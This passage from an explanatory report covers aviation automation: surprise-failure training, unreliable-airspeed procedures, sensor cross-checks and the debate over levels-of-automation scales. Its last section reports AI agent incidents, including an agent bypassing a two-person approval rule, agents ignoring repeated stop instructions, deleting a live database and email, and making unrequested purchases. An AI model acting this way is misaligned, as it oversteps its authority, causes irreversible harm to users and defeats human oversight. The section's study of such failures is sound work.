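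This is a large difference for a small change in training, and it was in pilots' recovery, not just their opinion of the session. But another test in the same experiment used a different fault. After take-off, the airspeed display began to fall one knot further below the true speed every second. Pilots could detect this by comparing the reading with the pitch, the ground speed or the feel of the controls. The unpredictable group took an average of 118 seconds to identify the fault and the predictable group took 136, but the difference was not significant. Unpredictable practice helped pilots handle a new version of the problem they had practised, but there was no clear sign that it helped them find a different problem faster.

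Landman also tested the pilots on the same day, so the experiment cannot show how long the benefit lasts. It seems sensible for airlines to vary the failures they most want crews to recognise in training, including false airspeed and altitude readings, rather than expect one surprising engine failure to prepare a crew for everything else.

### Does hand-flying help?

Regular hand-flying has weaker support than its popularity suggests, partly because it mostly exercises skills that pilots keep without much practice. Casner and colleagues still found some rustiness, and they recommend at least some practice on basic instruments. They doubt that following the flight director by hand is enough to keep instrument scanning sharp, because pilots who follow it don't have to scan the instruments themselves. Eleven of the 16 pilots they studied flew that way at least sometimes.

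To keep the more fragile skills, a pilot would also have to practise the thinking: working out the aircraft's position without the map, anticipating the next step, and comparing instruments. Casner and colleagues recommend practising this more often, in flight, in recurrent training or on simple computer simulators, but they did not test whether it works. No experiment described here assigned airline pilots to months of extra hand-flying and then measured how well they handled a surprise failure.

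When pilots practice manual flying on passenger flights, the pilot flying has less attention to spare and the other pilot has more to monitor. This may be acceptable in good weather and quiet airspace, but it is harder to justify during a complicated arrival.

The FAA's current advice to airlines on maintaining pilots' hand-flying skills is in its non-binding circular on flightpath management, AC 120-123. US regulations separately require simulator training in several manual tasks, including slow flight, an instrument departure and arrival, recovery from a full stall, and flight after the loss of reliable airspeed. Airlines have had to comply since March 2019 and must repeat this training every two years. The requirement grew out of the 2009 crash of a Colgan Air turboprop near Buffalo, New York, in which the captain pulled back on the controls after a stall warning.

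Another FAA circular, AC 120-111, covers training to prevent and recover from upsets, in which an aircraft leaves its normal range of attitudes or speeds. According to Halldale's *Improving Pilot Proficiency*, the circular emphasises training pilots to recognise early that the aircraft is leaving its intended path, and teaching instructors the limits of simulators. The same article calls simulator training for lost airspeed "problematic", so requiring pilots to practise it does not guarantee realistic practice.

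The General Aviation Joint Safety Committee recommends that private pilots practise hand-flying regularly, know the automation's limitations and be able to disconnect it quickly, according to AVweb.

In Europe, EASA's April 2013 safety information bulletin, *Manual Flight Training and Operations*, encourages airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand, both in training and on ordinary flights when conditions are suitable. European airlines must also train their pilots to prevent and recover from upsets. Neither the FAA's circular nor EASA's bulletin sets a minimum amount of hand-flying on passenger flights, and the research provides no obvious figure.

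### Can pilots learn to monitor better?

Structured monitoring gives pilots specific checks to do at set points, instead of a general instruction to pay attention. Airlines already require some of these checks. For example, when the flight management system calculates where to start a descent, the crew should check the result with a rough calculation. A common rule is to allow three nautical miles per 1,000 feet of descent. An aircraft that has to lose 30,000 feet needs about 90 miles, plus perhaps ten to slow down. If the computer shows 60, the pilots should look for a wrong wind or altitude entry before they start down.

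This kind of check makes pilots come up with their own answer before accepting the computer's, which should help against both mind-wandering and automation bias. But it detects only large errors and takes time at a busy point in the flight. Bhana's survey, which relies on pilots' own accounts, gives some indirect support for putting such checks in the manual.

Casner and colleagues suggest more active monitoring as an alternative to extra practice, but they ask whether people can get much better at watching a system that seldom fails. The observed flights showed that cross-checks have limits too. Structured monitoring is therefore a reasonable recommendation, but no one has measured its effect on missed failures.

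### Procedures for unreliable airspeed

Once pilots have noticed a false airspeed, the main procedure is to set a known pitch and thrust, which together produce a roughly predictable speed for a given weight and configuration. Several accidents pushed airlines towards such procedures. In February 1996, a Birgenair Boeing 757 with a blocked pitot tube crashed shortly after take-off from the Dominican Republic. The FAA's material on the accident includes a 1999 checklist, *Birgenair301 Airspeed checklist*, for crews who cannot find a reliable airspeed. Under the checklist, crews should hold the normal pitch and thrust for the phase of flight and look up exact values in a table. On approach, they should set up the aircraft for landing early and compare their ground speed with the reported wind.

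That comparison works because the inertial units calculate ground speed without using the pitot tubes. If they show 130 knots and the tower reports a 15-knot headwind, the aircraft is moving through the air at about 145 knots, and near sea level a correct airspeed indicator would show roughly the same. The estimate is less reliable higher up, where the air is thinner and the wind may differ from the tower's report.

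After Air France 447, airlines and the FAA worked hard to teach pilots to recognise unreliable airspeed, and manufacturers added some of the reasoning steps of experienced pilots to their checklists. The checklists still have weaknesses. On the 737-800, the alert for disagreeing airspeeds leads to a checklist whose only instruction is to go to another checklist. Etherington and colleagues also complain that the second checklist gives crews one set of pitch and thrust values and soon afterwards another, without explaining why or telling them to let the aircraft settle. Meanwhile, one pilot has to fly by hand, because the procedure calls for disconnecting the autopilot and autothrottle.

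### Showing which data are valid

A failed screen is a fairly simple problem because a neighbouring display usually shows its data automatically. Crews have a harder time when a working screen shows the wrong airspeed or altitude, according to the pilot guidance *Degraded Flight Instrument Display*. Engineers have tried to help by showing pilots where the data come from and what depends on them.

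NASA researchers designed a diagram for the 737-800 that showed how airspeed and other critical data travel from the sensors to the displays. It marked the faulty path in amber and gave the pitch and thrust needed for safe flight. Because the diagram replaced many written notes, the researchers could halve the unreliable-airspeed checklist and move the step for comparing the airspeed displays from the second page to the first.

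Twelve airline crews tried the 737 with and without the new aids. Each crew faced a blocked pitot tube in one condition and a hydraulic leak in the other. Six crews handled each failure with the aids, and the other six handled it without them.

| Measure | Standard display and checklist | New display and shorter checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Time to complete the airspeed checklist | 6.6 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
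| Crews that declared an emergency after the airspeed fault | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Time to complete the hydraulic checklist | 8.0 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The differences in time were statistically significant. Etherington and colleagues also call the difference in emergency declarations significant, but with groups this small, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The pilots' workload ratings did not differ significantly, though some pilots praised the aids for reducing workload.

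The study's design doesn't show that the display caused the whole gain. Every crew used the standard equipment first and the new equipment second, so practice in the simulator may account for some of the gain. The new equipment also included a shorter checklist, which takes less time to read regardless of the display.

The experiment mainly tested what crews did after they knew of a problem. A disagreement alert appeared about ten seconds after the pitot tube failed, and a loud false overspeed warning also sounded. One crew with the new aids descended before looking at the diagram or the checklist, and actually exceeded the aircraft's speed limit. The new aids are promising for diagnosis, but the result is little evidence of whether crews would notice a fault that triggers no alert.

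NASA tested versions of the diagram in three other experiments, with 34 crews in all. Etherington, Kramer and colleagues report mostly favourable ratings in *Information Management to Mitigate Loss of Control Airline Accidents*. Pilots flying rated the airspeed version's usability at 80 out of 100 in the first experiment and 67.5 in the second, when crews learned about it only in a classroom. The score rose to 75.3 in the third, when the researchers added simulator training. The checklist had also changed, but some pilots in the second experiment said they needed more training.

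These displays have drawbacks besides the training they require. Some pilots in the 12-crew experiment found the display cluttered and thought the failure should stand out more. If a diagram replaces part of a checklist, it becomes required equipment, which makes it more expensive to certify. An airline with a mixed fleet may have to train pilots on two ways of handling the same fault.

Two other display remedies have less evidence behind them. Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment supports showing status instead of commands when an aid may be wrong, but it tested only one kind of problem, and a pilot with no time to think may still need a command. Mumaw and Wood have argued for showing how close the automation is to its limits, but in the work described here this is only a recommendation. Such a display should help pilots whose autopilot is compensating for ice or uneven thrust, but only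 if they look at it and understand it.

### Checking sensors against something different

Extra sensors of the same design help little when ice blocks them all. In a simulator session, Etherington and colleagues blocked the pitot tubes of two recently certified aircraft types one after another.

When the first tube failed, neither aircraft alerted the crew. After the second failure, one displayed an advisory message and the other still displayed nothing. After the third, one aircraft switched the left display to a calculated backup speed and warned both pilots. The other warned that the standby airspeed had failed, although that was the only correct reading left. Its automation stayed engaged and followed the false speed. During a descent, it kept adding power and took the aircraft beyond its design limits.

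A backup speed can avoid this mistake if it comes from a different kind of measurement. One method uses the angle of attack. In steady flight, the wings must produce lift equal to the aircraft's weight, and a wing at a larger angle can do so at a lower speed. The computer can therefore calculate the speed from

V = √(2W / (ρ × S × C))

Here W is the weight in newtons, S is the wing area in square metres and ρ is the density of air at sea level, 1.225 kilograms per cubic metre. C is the lift coefficient, which the computer looks up from the angle of attack and the flap setting. V, in metres per second, approximates the reading of a correct airspeed indicator.

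Suppose an aircraft with a mass of 65,000 kilograms has a wing area of 125 square metres. If its lift coefficient, C, is 0.5, its speed is 129 metres per second, or about 251 knots. If the angle of attack increases until C is 0.72, the speed must have fallen to about 209 knots. A reading of 250 knots from a blocked pitot tube would then disagree with the calculation, even if two other blocked tubes gave the same reading.

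The backup speed can also be wrong. If the crew enter a weight that is 10% too high, the calculated speed will be about 5% too high. Ice on the wing changes the lift it produces at a given angle, and the angle-of-attack vanes can freeze. In November 2008, an XL Airways Airbus A320 stalled and crashed off the French coast after its computers rejected the one working vane because the two frozen vanes agreed. In the NASA experiments, researchers tested a backup speed based on angle of attack together with the diagram and checklist, so its separate benefit is unknown.

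An invented example shows why the choice of alert threshold matters. A computer compares the pitot speed with the backup speed once a minute on two-hour flights. When both systems work, the difference varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 6 knots. A pitot tube then becomes blocked during a climb of 2,000 feet per minute. With the figures used earlier for a tube blocked at 5,000 feet, the error in the pitot speed grows by about 33 knots over the first 1,000 feet.

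| Difference that triggers an alert | False alerts per 1,000 flights | Time for the error to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 knots | About 5,500 | 11 seconds |
| 18 knots | About 320 | 16 seconds |
| 30 knots | About 0.07 | 27 seconds |

In this example, pilots would soon ignore the earlier alert but could take seriously one that came 16 seconds later. Real errors are more complicated because a wrong weight, for instance, affects every comparison on the flight. A blocked tube also produces no difference to detect until the aircraft changes speed or altitude.

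Boeing's redesign of MCAS, the 737 MAX's trim function, is the best-known case of a sensor comparison added after accidents. According to van Paassen and colleagues, the redesigned MCAS stays off when the angle-of-attack sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees. On Lion Air 610, the false reading was about 21 degrees too high, so the new version would not have activated. The crew would still have had to deal with the stick shaker, the disagreeing airspeeds and the related checklists. When the FAA cleared the aircraft to return to service in November 2020, it therefore required simulator training for pilots and a working alert for sensor disagreement on every aircraft, in addition to the new software. The software almost certainly prevents the dangerous action, but the training and the alert still depend on how the crew respond.

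### Warning the crew earlier, or handing back the work

The FAA's certification guidance for autopilots, AC 25.1329-1C, uses the nickname "bark before bite" for its advice on the danger of an autopilot suddenly disconnecting at the end of its control range. It recommends alerting the crew if the autopilot is holding the aircraft in a condition, such as badly out of trim, that would demand exceptional skill or alertness after a disconnection.

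Such an alert might have helped on China Airlines 006, where the autopilot reached its limit about a minute before the captain disconnected it. But an early warning cannot help when the autopilot disconnects because its data suddenly become invalid, as on Air France 447. The alert also must not go off during the large, brief corrections that an autopilot makes in turbulence, or crews will learn to dismiss it. The guidance is based on experience in service, which shows that the problem occurs but not how much the alert improves recovery.

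Adaptive automation addresses the problem earlier by changing how much of the work the person does. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested it in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, using tasks like those in the complacency experiments, in which automation monitored the gauges. Like earlier participants, the volunteers caught few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes.

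The experimenters then handed the gauge task back to some participants for ten minutes before returning it to the automation. They did the same for others only if those participants had been monitoring poorly. Both groups later caught significantly more automation failures than people whose gauges had stayed automated. Unlike most of the display and training studies, this experiment directly measured how well people detected failures.

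The benefit came with extra work, because for those ten minutes people had three tasks to do by hand instead of two. If an airliner's computer handed back work automatically, it could do so just as a controller changed the runway, and pilots would have one more automatic change to keep track of. A crew can avoid that problem by choosing when to take over, which is similar to Bainbridge's proposal of manual control for part of every shift. But the volunteers took back the same task whose automation later failed, whereas a pilot who spends ten minutes steering by hand with the autothrottle on has not practised watching the speed.

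## Should the scales of levels be kept?

A pilot who steers by hand with the autothrottle on has moved to a lower level of automation, but still leaves the speed to a machine. Critics of the scales think such cases reveal a basic flaw. They argue that levels describe how to divide work, when designers mostly need to know how a person and a machine will depend on each other while doing it. Defenders reply that a simple ranking can be useful without being a complete design method.

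### Work that doesn't divide neatly

US military planners had tried to use the levels as milestones in developing future unmanned vehicles. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by a Defense Science Board task force of independent advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, called this unproductive. The task force had reviewed many Defense Department-funded studies of levels and concluded that they focused too much on the computer and too little on how it would work with its operator. The studies also implied that a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission. In practice, a mission consists of many functions, several running at once, and the computer's share of each can change from minute to minute.

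A vehicle's level also leaves out the people who support it. Planners had expected to fly 20 continuous drone patrols, but demand grew to 85, and it became common for 170 people to support a combat air patrol. The task force wanted designers to look at three things instead: the decisions people make at each rank, from pilot to mission commander; how the division of work changes during a mission; and the drawbacks of each increase in automation, such as less resilience in unexpected conditions. It offered this framework as a starting point for the department to refine and had not tested it.

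Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) pointed out in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that "autonomy" can mean either being able to do a task without help or being free from outside control. Suppose a machine can find the options, choose one and carry it out, but does nothing until a person asks. It belongs near the middle of the ten-level undersea scale, although it is fully autonomous in the first sense and not at all in the second.

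The level also depends on how broadly the analyst defines the task. In a US contest for driverless vehicles, some entries could follow a road but couldn't deal with traffic, so they were fully autonomous at following an empty road but only partly autonomous at driving through a town. Similarly, an automatic landing system is fully automatic if the task is to touch down on the runway, but only partly automatic if the task includes deciding whether it is safe to land.

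Johnson and colleagues' main objection is that handing part of a task to a machine changes the rest of the task. Someone now has to set up the machine, monitor it and be ready to stop it. At level 6 of the undersea scale, the person must pay attention to be able to stop an action, but the 1978 table has no entry for monitoring or stopping the computer.

Designers might accept these problems if levels predicted how well people would perform. Jamieson and Skraaning, who ran the nuclear experiment described earlier, think levels don't predict this in complex work. They were responding to David Kaber, who helped devise the taxonomy of four functions in ten combinations and wants more detailed levels with predictions attached. More detailed levels would require more data. On the hypothetical scale from 0 to 3 used earlier, the four stages allow 4⁴ = 256 combinations, and researchers would need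 results for each in both normal operation and failure. Endsley and Kiris's experiment covered five conditions. A good theory could fill the gaps, but the two sides disagree about whether the existing theory is good enough.

Jamieson and Skraaning also describe people who tried to use levels and gave up. Several airlines wrote policies around a strict hierarchy, then revised them after gaining experience in training and operations. A group of oil-drilling engineers spent five or six meetings reviewing the levels. At a 2014 workshop, their speaker asked whether anyone found the idea useful, and nobody said yes. The airlines' experience is the stronger evidence because they had used levels in daily work, while the workshop produced only attendees' opinions.

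### Control as a separate dimension

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that a single scale makes every increase in automation look like a loss of human control. He puts automation and human control on separate axes. An airbag has high automation and low human control, because nobody has time to intervene. Riding a bicycle is the reverse, and a mousetrap is low on both. For complex work in changing conditions, he wants designers to aim for high levels of both, as with surgical robots that let surgeons make more precise cuts.

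Two imaginary autothrottles show why this separation is useful. Both hold speed equally well and report their actions in the same way. If the pilot pushes the thrust levers forward, one disconnects and leaves them there, while the other pulls them back. Both are close to level 7 on the undersea scale, but the pilot has more control over the first. On Turkish Airlines 1951, the autothrottle behaved like the second, pulling the levers back after the first officer had pushed them forward.

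However, Shneiderman gives no unit for measuring control. A pilot who can disconnect a system at any time has full authority over it, but has little real control if nothing draws their attention to the need to disconnect it. Putting control and automation on separate axes also doesn't show whether more automation makes people slower to take over, because a pilot may have every means of intervening and still be out of the loop.

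The 737 MAX is an awkward example for Shneiderman's framework. He classes MCAS, the function that trimmed the nose down, as excessive automation. He says its designers believed it couldn't fail, so they left it out of the manual and didn't train pilots to override it. But Boeing had planned for an MCAS failure and misjudged how pilots would experience it. Boeing's redesign also kept the automatic trim and added a sensor comparison, a fix that doesn't follow from a general warning against too much automation.

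Critics of the levels also disagree about what should replace them. Johnson and colleagues want to design machines that can work with people as teammates. Shneiderman rejects that idea and wants computers to remain devices that people operate. An engineer who abandons the levels still has to choose between these approaches.

### What the defenders claim

In *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan answers the complaint that levels give designers too little guidance by pointing out that the 1978 paper was never meant to provide it. He and Verplank wanted to counter the popular idea that a system was either automated or not. The title of their table also limited it to a single decision, as Johnson and colleagues acknowledge. This is a good defence of the original table, but a weaker one of the four-stage model of 2000, which Sheridan helped to develop and which offered designers a procedure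 for choosing levels.

In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defends the degree of automation as a model of a trade-off. He argues that simplifying the model in some ways and elaborating it in others can address some of Kaber's concerns about using it in design.

This model has the advantage that experiments can contradict it. It predicts that people will handle a failure worse when automation chooses the action than when it only analyses the situation, and researchers can test this by giving two groups the same fault. Even the nuclear experiment that critics cite against the model compared four degrees of automation. Advice to support interdependence is harder to test until someone specifies which kind of support should improve which result.

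Endsley gives levels a smaller role. In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), she describes an "automation conundrum" in which, as automation increases and becomes more reliable, operators become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over. Her model of how people oversee automation also covers monitoring, trust and interface design. In her slides, *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, she presents the level as one design choice alongside which functions to automate and when. This concedes much of the critics' case, since a designer who knows only the level is missing most of what the model requires.

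In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) proposes using both approaches at different times. He reviewed the methods in a 2018 special issue of a journal and matched them to project phases. Levels are most useful at the start, when engineers sketch which jobs people and machines might do. The interdependence analysis that Johnson and colleagues presented in that issue comes later, because it requires information about the planned work and what each party can do. Engineers can then refine the analysis by watching people use prototypes.

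This order is sensible because the later analysis takes much more work. Asking six questions about each of 30 functions produces a table with 180 entries, many of which will be useless if the basic design changes. But Kaber did not report a project that had followed his schedule, and noted that some of the methods were still under development.

Kaber earlier defended levels as handy and argued that researchers shouldn't discard them without a replacement. Jamieson and Skraaning think the second argument discourages the search for something better. They are right that having no replacement doesn't make a level any more informative. But critics who want engineers to switch methods also need evidence that the new method produces better systems. Johnson and colleagues supported their method in 2011 with arguments and a worked example, and the Defense Science Board supported its framework mainly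 with expert judgement.

Another response is to repair a scale that doesn't work. Inagaki and Sheridan (2018), in *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition*, worked out the best design for a Level 3 car's request that the driver take over. They concluded that such a car doesn't fit the definition of Level 3, so at least one level is missing. The 2026 edition of the driving scale still has the same six levels. Adding a level might make the classification more accurate, but wouldn't answer critics who object to classifying cars this way at all. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, one of Kaber's own criticisms was that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome.

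### One autothrottle, described twice

Automatic speed control on approach shows what an engineer could learn from each kind of description. Suppose the autothrottle works as it did on Turkish Airlines 1951, taking its height from the left radio altimeter and closing the throttles just before touchdown. A description by stage and level might look like this:

| Stage | What the autothrottle does | What the pilots do | Level |
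|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Receives speed, height and flap setting | Read the instruments | High |
| Information analysis | Compares actual and target speed; works out whether the aircraft is about to land | Can make the same comparisons | High |
| Decision selection | Chooses the thrust, including idle for landing | Choose the target speed | High |
| Action implementation | Moves the thrust levers | Can move the levers or disconnect the autothrottle | High |

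The table shows that a false height can affect the engines without any pilot acting on it. An engineer could compare this design with one that recommends a thrust setting and leaves the pilot to move the levers. With the same faulty altimeter, the second design would recommend idle thrust while the aircraft was still too high above the runway, but the pilot could question it. The comparison gives a testable prediction that crews will catch the false height more often with the second design.

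But every entry in the table is the same whether or not the altimeter works. An engineer could fill it in without asking whether the pilots know which altimeter the autothrottle uses, or how they would notice a wrong reading.

In an interdependence analysis, the engineer asks what each party needs from the other. Johnson and colleagues emphasise that people should be able to see what a machine is doing, predict what it will do next and direct it. The table below applies this idea to the autothrottle.

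| | What the pilots need | What the autothrottle needs | What happens if the left altimeter reads −8 feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | The speed, thrust and mode, and the height the autothrottle is using | A correct height, or a signal that the altimeters disagree | Pilots can see the false height and the RETARD label, but may not know that they are connected. The autothrottle gets no fault signal. |
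| Predict | When the throttles will close and when they will open again | Whether the aircraft is about to land | Pilots expect thrust to increase after they set the landing flaps, but it stays at idle. The autothrottle follows its logic for touchdown. |
| Direct | A way to stop the autothrottle using the bad reading, and to add thrust that stays on | A way to have the pilots confirm a doubtful height | The autothrottle closes the throttles without asking. Pilots have to disconnect it as well as push the levers forward. |

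Each problem in the last column suggests a change to the design. Engineers could display the height the autothrottle is using, compare it with the other altimeter's reading and alert the crew if the two differ. They could also make the autothrottle disconnect when a pilot pushes the levers forward. The hardest part of the failure was knowing when idle thrust should end, as the row on prediction shows.

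This analysis is much easier to write after an accident, because an engineer who doesn't think of a false height won't include it. Boeing did know of the problem by 2004, but relied on pilots having enough warnings. With the table, its engineers would have had to name those warnings and consider whether a busy crew would notice them, though they could still have written "airspeed display" without giving it much thought.

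The scales help an engineer choose between an autothrottle and a system that only gives advice. Once the engineer has chosen the autothrottle, the interdependence analysis is more helpful for designing its displays and controls. The scales are therefore worth keeping for rough comparisons and for planning experiments, as long as nobody treats a low level as proof that people can handle a failure.

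### Levels for AI agents

Researchers are now applying levels to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as writing code or buying things for a user. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes frameworks that rank agents by the user's role, from operator to observer. Some researchers argue that nobody should build agents at the top of such a scale.

Wang and colleagues collected 695 publicly reported incidents from two databases and identified 12 kinds of failure, including exceeding instructions and taking irreversible actions. They classed 453 incidents as low autonomy, where the user took part in each of the system's contributions, and the other 242 as high autonomy, where the agent acted on its own between the points where a person was involved. All 12 kinds of failure occurred at both levels.

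However, failures at low autonomy often involved something the system had written, such as a false accusation, while failures at high autonomy often involved something the agent had already done. For example, when a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen for about $31, whereas an agent that could only report what it found would have given him a list.

The level may still matter, because some kinds of failure were much more common at one level than the other. In 54 of the high-autonomy incidents (22%), a failure was visible but nobody had a real chance to stop the action, compared with 6 of the low-autonomy ones (1.3%). Unhealthy dependence on the system was more common at low autonomy, with 49 incidents (11%) compared with 5 at high autonomy (2%). With hundreds of incidents and only 12 broad categories, it isn't very surprising that each category contains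 a few cases from both levels.

Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from these differences in numbers, because public records don't show how common each failure is. The high-autonomy incidents also come mostly from later years, when the systems were more capable. The team checked a sample of 280 database records that their search had not selected and found 23 more relevant incidents, none of which required a new category. Finding those 23 suggests that the search missed about a quarter of the total.

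The critics' complaint that one label hides important differences applies here too. The high-autonomy group includes agents whose users approve a plan in advance, which gives them a chance to prevent a mistake, and agents whose users see only a summary afterwards. It also includes a fatal Tesla crash in which the driver had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds during 37 minutes on Autopilot. Drivers are supposed to supervise Autopilot, but Wang and colleagues classified incidents by what people were actually doing.

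Interdependence matters as well, because an approval step works only if the agent can't get around it. Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's access, bypassed a rule that two people must approve certain changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. In another incident, a user told an agent several times to stop deleting her email, but had to go to her computer to shut the agent down. Asking what the user could observe, predict and direct might have revealed both weaknesses. But those questions don't cover whether anyone can undo an action, which Wang and colleagues consider separately. This mattered in the email incident, because the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 messages by the time the user regained control.

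The study also supports the defenders of the scales, because the researchers needed levels to compare the incidents. Wang and colleagues want incident databases to record the agent's level of autonomy, along with details such as how many actions it took after the last human input and whether anyone could reverse the result. They treat the level as one useful fact about an incident, much as Endsley treats it as one design choice.

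Findings about pilots may not transfer directly to people who use AI agents. Pilots train on equipment with a fixed set of functions, whereas an agent's user may have no training and may give it an open-ended task in ordinary language. An airline could teach its pilots the exact conditions that make an autothrottle close the throttles, but nobody can give users a complete list of what an agent might do. An agent also may not follow instructions, so technical limits on what it can access are especially important. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database after the founder had repeatedly told it not to change anything.
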